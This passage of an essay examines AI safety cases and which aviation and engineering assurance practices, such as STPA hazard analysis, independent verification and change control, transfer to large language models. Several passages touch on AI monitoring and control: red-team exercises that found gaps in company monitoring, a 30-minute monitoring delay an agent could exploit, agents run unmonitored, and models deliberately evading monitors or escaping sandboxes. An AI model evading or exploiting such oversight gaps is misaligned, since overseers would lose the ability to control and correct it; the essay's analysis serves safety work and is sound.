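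The Nimrod's safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review reprinted in the London Review of Books, but it missed the danger. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other failings, including routine outsourcing, obscure language and too little input from the people who operated the aircraft. He had recommended the name "Risk Case" to remind authors that their job was to manage risk. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

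The Nimrod accident, which critics often cite as evidence against safety cases in general, also gives a reason to use them. Haddon-Cave's review concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the accident. The actual safety case was poorly written and made things worse by giving false reassurance.

AI developers face an even stronger temptation to rely on a past record. They can argue that earlier models caused no catastrophe, much as the Nimrod safety case relied on 30 years of successful flying, and Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as one of its four supports. But the Nimrod remained the same type of aircraft, whereas a new language model differs from its predecessor in the capabilities that matter, so its predecessor's record is weaker evidence. Anthropic doesn't rely on that record alone, and it warns that capabilities and tendencies might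 change suddenly with scale, while the Nimrod safety case gave no similar warning about ageing fuel pipes.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that the safety case format itself contributes to confirmation bias, because a person asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this bias among Leveson's main criticisms and notes that they closely match Haddon-Cave's. The bias may also spread to the regulator, who reads a persuasive argument for safety and adopts its reasoning instead of looking for flaws in it.

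Some practitioners doubt that safety cases are worse than other methods in this respect. In a mailing-list thread headed *NYTimes*, Ladkin (2014) asked why the people who approve civil aircraft don't suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, had noticed no systematic bias among assessors of safety cases and reported that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment under both systems. These are the impressions of experienced people, but it is hard to notice bias from the inside. Hobbs cites research suggesting that an untainted safety case is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

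Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also take the bias seriously, although they work on safety cases themselves. They dismiss some other objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. That reply is fair for railways and reactors, but it doesn't hold for most of the AI literature, which Habli, Feakins and Morgan later criticised for treating safety cases as something written at the end.

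Bias is a particular concern for AI companies because the company that writes the safety case also gains from releasing the model. Anthropic tried to address this by asking its model Claude to review the August report. The Next Web reports that Claude objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative about alignment, and that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair. People can check a specific objection like this one on its merits, even if they doubt that a model can judge whether it is itself dangerous.

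### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

Nobody has shown that safety cases work without proof. Sujan et al. (2016) mention studies that found a lack of evidence that they are an effective tool for regulators. Their effect is hard to measure because serious accidents are rare and industries that adopted safety cases usually changed much else at the same time. After Piper Alpha, for example, a fall in offshore deaths could have come from the safety cases, a new regulator, or the shock of the disaster.

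Habli and colleagues reply that hardly anyone has answered this question for other safety activities either. The point is sound, and it also applies to formal verification at very low failure rates. So a regulator can't cite a proven record as a reason to choose safety cases. Leveson suspects that companies favour them for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replies that complying with the rules was neither cheap nor easy, and that it made operators take much more responsibility for managing their risks. If so, the benefit probably comes from preparing the case, and a company that only copied the document would get little from it.

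### Telling a working case from a ritual

One test of a safety case is whether anything would have been different if the company had never written it. The Nimrod would have flown anyway. A working safety case changes somebody's decision, at least occasionally, and its author should be able to say in advance which result would stop a release. The August report passes part of this test. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk, and The Next Web reports that senior people argued on both sides first. Anthropic also disclosed facts that a purely promotional document would have left out. The blogger thezvi discusses some of them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources and a production run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. The August report is less encouraging on thresholds. If METR is right that the models may already have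 crossed the early warning threshold, the result that should have triggered a response was too ambiguous to do so.

Another sign is that people who don't want the case to succeed get to attack it. METR lists two such exercises in 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring. New vulnerabilities turned up both times. Although this reflects badly on the monitoring, it shows the process is useful, because each company now has a list of defeaters that its own staff had missed. METR has also written an assessment itself instead of reviewing a company's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR had no product to release.

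Proof can help with some steps in a safety case. Anthropic relies partly on sandboxes, which are meant to confine an agent to certain files and programs. A theorem like seL4's could support the claim that an agent cannot escape, but no comparable theorem supports the claim that a model has no hidden aims. The case for that claim is limited by the quality of the tests and of the people trying to break them.

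## Which other engineering practices transfer to large models

In older industries, most of the work behind a safety case happens before anyone writes the argument. Engineers look for hazards, decide how much evidence each component needs, trace requirements to tests, control changes and investigate failures, and outsiders check the results. None of these practices requires a proof, but each relies on an assumption about the system that large models don't always meet.

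### One unsafe action of a calendar agent

Many methods of hazard analysis start with a failed part, such as a stuck valve, and work out what would follow. But software often causes harm even when every part works as designed. Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) therefore examines how the parts of a system control one another. As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it, the analyst starts with losses, then identifies the hazards that could cause them, the unsafe control actions that could lead to those hazards, and finally the constraints that would prevent those actions.

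A control action is anything one part of a system does to direct another. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists four ways a control action can be unsafe: it doesn't happen when it should, it causes a hazard by happening, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts for the wrong length of time.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt STPA to a language model agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list and change events and send email. In their example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at noon, when they already have a meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and reveals the medical appointment.

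The analysis begins with what the people affected could lose. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The colleagues value prompt notice, so late news is also a loss. The analysis then considers four ways the agent's power to send email could cause harm. If the agent sends nothing, Bob turns up at noon. If it explains the change in too much detail, it reveals the appointment. If it writes before the user has agreed, Bob may rearrange his day for nothing. If it stops after emailing the first of several attendees, the others never find out.

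To prevent the leak, Doshi and colleagues require that a notification leave out private information unless the user authorises it. A program can't check that sentence as it stands, so they turn it into a rule about data:

every call to the email tool must exclude data that is private to the recipient

A separate program would intercept each call before it ran, so enforcing the rules wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The researchers tested the idea in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for counterexamples. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules, but found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length when the model included them. Under the rules, the agent could still move a meeting and tell the participants.

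The researchers had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls. The rule also relies on labels that mark which data is private, so it fails if a label is wrong. One of the stricter policies they mention forbids any email after the agent has listed the calendar's events. That would prevent the leak, but after reading the calendar to find the clash, the agent could no longer email Bob about the new time. Other options, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent or using approved templates, avoid this problem.

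Doshi and colleagues started from a harm a calendar assistant could cause and derived a rule precise enough to check, without having to specify everything a good assistant should do. But they deliberately chose a narrow agent because they think the wide scope of a general-purpose agent makes precise safety requirements difficult to state.

### Hazards inside an AI company

STPA can also cover the people and procedures around a model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. It reconstructs the company's safeguards from public documents by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

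One unsafe control action in the analysis is a stop command issued to the agent too late. The command may work perfectly, but the warning may have sat in a queue, or the company's procedure for deciding may have taken too long. The source material for the analysis describes a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that ran a command every ten seconds would run 180 of them. Testing the model alone would never reveal this hazard, because it comes from the speed of the company's response.

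The researchers also used a related method to look for gaps in the published safety frameworks. They found four duties with no named owner, including incident reporting and the authority to pause or restrict a model, although the documents do name someone who can expand a deployment. The companies may well have someone who can restrict a model but not say so publicly.

A third method is to look for ways a system can degrade even when everyone does their job. For example, exceptions to permission rules accumulate, and staff delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each change is reasonable on its own, but each also weakens the system's safeguards, and code checks cover only one change at a time.

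Carlucci and colleagues had to adapt the methods very little, which is good evidence that an AI company could use them, but not that the hazards are real. The researchers had no operational data, did not rank their findings, and accept that other analysts would have produced a different list. The method for gradual degradation also assumes that nobody is trying to defeat the controls, so it doesn't cover a model that deliberately evades monitoring. A company with its own incident records could fill most of these gaps, but the method would still not cover deliberate evasion.

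### Independent verification

DO-178C, the aviation software guidelines, requires independent checks where software failure would be most severe. *Towards Modified Condition/Decision Coverage of Rust* (2024) notes that at the two most critical levels, A and B, the required test coverage must be achieved "with independence".

Independent review works only if reviewers can see the evidence, know what standard to apply, and notice mistakes that the builders missed. Nothing about a large model rules this out, but current arrangements fall short. METR's reviews exposed weak arguments in Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic could have vetoed publication. No law requires a particular strength of evidence, so reviewers have to decide for themselves how much is enough.

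AI also makes independence harder to achieve. Models often fail on the same inputs, as they did in *Humanity's First Exam*, so a company that has one model check another's work may not get an independent check. Human reviewers can lose independence too. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a coding agent submits an explanation with its changes, and reviewers who read it tend to confirm it instead of judging the code afresh. Having reviewers read the code before the explanation would take almost no extra effort.

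Independent checking works best when the checker can tell for certain whether an output is right. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, suggests in a paper for other aviation authorities that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Proof assistants already check AI-written proofs this way. The approach doesn't work for a chatbot's advice on a divorce or a tumour, because the checker would need to be an expert and might still be unsure.

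### Safety integrity levels

Engineers can't examine every component as closely as they examine flight controls, so they assign each one a level based on how bad its failure would be. The level determines how much evidence they need. In DO-178C, level A covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level D covers software whose failure would have only minor effects. Other industries have similar scales, often called safety integrity levels.

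The scheme assumes that a component has a known function, so that someone can work out the worst result of its failure, but a general-purpose model has no single function. The same model might edit a poem in one session and change the settings of a pumping station in another. Rating it for its most dangerous possible use would put it at the top level, and rating it for its usual use would be meaningless. A company can still rate each deployment separately if it controls what the deployment can do.

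It also assumes that engineers know what extra work would justify a higher level. Aviation has no agreed answer for learned components at the highest levels. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, three industry engineers, report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B. The agency also won't let a developer claim a lower level for a network merely because the network is a small part of a larger system.

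General standards are no further along. ISO 22440, on functional safety and AI systems, is a draft, according to slides by ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical products. Road vehicles, however, have had a specification on safety and AI, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024.

### Why requirement tracing breaks

DO-178C calls for engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backward catches functions nobody asked for, because if a reviewer finds a line that doesn't trace to any requirement, someone has to justify it or delete it.

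In a trained network, the chain from requirement to code to test breaks at the code. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that the training process and the resulting weights take the place of source code, and that the requirements document specifies neither. An engineer can still write a requirement and a test for it, but can't point to the weights that implement the requirement.

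Test coverage also stops working for neural networks. If an ordinary program sounds an alarm below 500 feet, a test at 1,000 feet leaves the alarm's code unused, and a coverage tool shows that the tests are incomplete. In a neural network, every input passes through essentially the whole calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test can therefore achieve 100% coverage, so the measure can't reveal which inputs the engineer forgot to test.

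"Fifty Years of Specification Completeness" also attributes the failure of tracing to unpredictable outputs, but that is a weaker argument, because tracing would fail even for a perfectly repeatable network. A network with fixed weights gives the same answer to the same input, apart from rounding, and Bezzecchi and colleagues stress that its outputs are not random.

For a large language model, the more serious problem is losing backward traceability, the ability to trace each part of a system to a requirement. Developers can write the requirement "refuses to help make a nerve agent" and attach thousands of tests to it, but the model also has many abilities that no requirement mentions. A reviewer can't find these abilities by looking for parts that trace to no requirement, because none of the model's parts can be traced to one.

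### Learning assurance

European regulators propose instead to examine how engineers produced the network, an approach the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls learning assurance. EASA reasoned in 2021 that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data will carry over to "unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a developer would have to state the conditions in which the network will operate and show that the training data covers them without important gaps or wrong labels. The developer would also set performance targets, test the network on separate data, and give a limit on how much worse it could do on inputs it has not seen. Each version would need a record of how it was made, from raw data to finished network. Finally, the developer would show that the version on the aircraft behaves like the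 one that was trained, since moving a network to smaller hardware can change its outputs.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) prefers to learn from individual products. Its first example is a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it because little could go wrong. The network is rated only level D, since the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. It also replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so the engineers presumably had correct answers to check it against. Collins and the FAA have agreed on what evidence would show that the network meets the rules.

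People in the industry disagree about how much needs to change. The FAA's *Technical Discipline* page says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". Ford, who described Collins's approach in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, sees no need to "reinvent assurance" and would judge each feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety. His approach is reasonable for a feature that suggests altitudes, because a pilot can ignore a bad suggestion. It would be much weaker for a network that lands the plane, where the behaviour that matters includes cases nobody has tested.

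The joint European and American standard, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is supposed to bring the two approaches together. Its first version covers only levels up to C, and only networks that learn from labelled examples before delivery and don't change afterwards. It leaves out information security and human factors. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in December 2026 EUROCAE still listed the standard as a draft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has doubts about it because it emphasises the development process over the finished network. Feakins and colleagues made the opposite complaint about safety cases for AI, which they think focus too much on the finished model.

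EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposed regulations on AI in November 2025, and the comment period closed in March. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that responses to those comments were still pending and that a second proposal would follow for particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that adds coverage of reinforcement learning and systems that may operate with no person present.

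Learning assurance is a poor fit for large language models because it depends on a declared set of operating conditions, and a chatbot's users can ask about anything. Without that declaration, nobody can show that the training data covers the conditions of use, and no test set is representative. Developers also train these models partly by reinforcement learning, which the first version of ED-324 excludes. The record-keeping would still transfer well. Developers can document which data and training runs produced each version, and anyone investigating a failure would want those records.

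### Change control

Once an authority has approved an aircraft system, anyone who changes it must work out which evidence the change affects. For learned components, EASA's guidance extends this rule to the hardware and software that run the network, so moving an unchanged network to a different processor requires a new analysis. The FAA will initially approve only networks that stop learning before delivery.

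Change control for a language model has to cover the instructions the company gives it, the tools it can use and the filters around it, as well as its parameters, because all of these affect its behaviour. The parameters are easy to freeze, since they are a file and anyone can check whether two copies match. Version records can also go wrong in mundane ways. "Who Analyses the Analyser?" applied STPA to a hazard analysis tool built around a language model, and the hazards included two documents silently attributed to different versions of the model, and guiding principles that changed between runs.

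Working out the effects of a change is much harder. Retraining can make test results as well as proofs out of date, so in principle developers would need to gather all the evidence about the model's behaviour again. They can easily rerun automated tests, but not a trial with human volunteers or three weeks of attacks by outside experts.

Safeguards can also go out of date when the model changes. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that installs a more capable agent overnight while its monitors remain tuned to the old one. They would require the company to detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. Analysts can also apply STPA to the people who change the model. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats a data scientist's modification of a language model as a control action and considers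 what would happen if it were missing, wrong, late, out of order, too long or cut short.

### Incident reporting

Incident reporting lets an industry learn from a failure before it happens again somewhere else. It needs someone to notice the failure, a record of what happened, and a person responsible for acting on the report. It doesn't require anyone to understand the component's inner workings beforehand, so it should suit large models well.

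The records are fairly easy to provide. EASA's guidance already asks developers to record data from AI systems for accident investigations, much as a flight recorder does. A company can also log an agent's commands and the model's version, but the logs must be thorough. "Who Analyses the Analyser?" lists an unlogged call to the model as one of its hazards.

Responsibility is less clear, at least in public. Carlucci and colleagues found no named owner for incident reporting in the frameworks they studied, or for the assessments and summaries of catastrophic risk that California law requires. They suggest publishing aggregate figures, such as the time from an alert to an intervention, and giving an auditor the full data in confidence. This would let outsiders see whether safeguards were becoming less effective without showing attackers where the gaps are.

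The weakest point in incident reporting for large models is noticing the failure. An engine failure on an aircraft is hard to miss, but if a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice, the harm may come weeks later, and both the patient and the developer may fail to connect it with the conversation. Reports will therefore be more complete for agents inside a company, whose actions leave traces in the company's systems, than for advice to the public.

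### What Waymo can count

A record of real use can provide evidence of a driverless car's safety without anyone having to specify a pedestrian in pixels. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (November 2026) reports Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

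Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes is strong evidence because it covers 270 million miles. If comparable drivers had one injury crash per million miles, they would have 270 over that distance. An 82% reduction would leave about 49, and luck could hardly explain so large a difference. The main reason for doubt is that Waymo did the analysis itself and chose which human drivers to count as comparable.

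The evidence is much weaker for rarer harms. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, 270 million miles without one would not show that the cars were safer, because the 3/*n* rule would only put their rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles.

An average can also miss a dangerous kind of mistake. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, so these events would not have added any injury crashes to its figures. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls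 On The Same Day* (November 2026).

Because a car operates in a bounded area, California could close the freeways to Waymo and leave it the city streets, where the company was still giving more than half a million rides a week. Nobody can restrict part of a general-purpose model's use so cleanly. A developer can tell a model not to discuss nerve agents, but a user can describe the chemistry without naming the weapon.

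Crashes involving Waymo's cars are also easy to count, because each happens at a known time and place and usually leaves damage. Their rate per mile can be compared with that of human drivers on similar roads. Chatbot use has no comparable unit, since a conversation can be ten minutes about a recipe or ten minutes about a suicidal thought. It also has no human baseline, because nobody knows how often people give each other disastrous advice. For the worst harms, such as a pathogen designed with a model's help, waiting for enough cases to count would mean allowing the harm that safety work is meant to prevent.

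The developer of a narrow product built on a large model could still use Waymo's approach. A hospital that used a model to write up doctors' dictation could count wrong drug doses per thousand notes and compare that rate with human typists' rate. The developer could not use the result to show that the model was safe for any other task or in any other hospital.

### How the practices rate

The ratings below are for a general-purpose language model.

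| Practice | Does it transfer? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Directly | It needs a defined deployment, not an explanation of the model |
| Incident reporting | Directly | It needs records and a responsible person, though some harms go unnoticed |
| Independent verification | With changes | Reviewers need fuller access and an agreed standard |
| Safety integrity levels | With changes | The level must apply to each use, and the top levels lack accepted methods |
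| Tracing requirements to tests | With changes | Tests can cite a requirement but only sample the behaviour |
| Change control | With changes | Versions are easy to freeze, but retraining reopens all the evidence |
| Tracing the design back to requirements | Hardly at all | No requirement explains any particular parameter |
| Learning assurance, as aviation defines it | Hardly at all | The model has no declared operating conditions |
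| A safety record against a human baseline | Hardly at all | Outside narrow products, nobody can count the harm or find a fair comparison |
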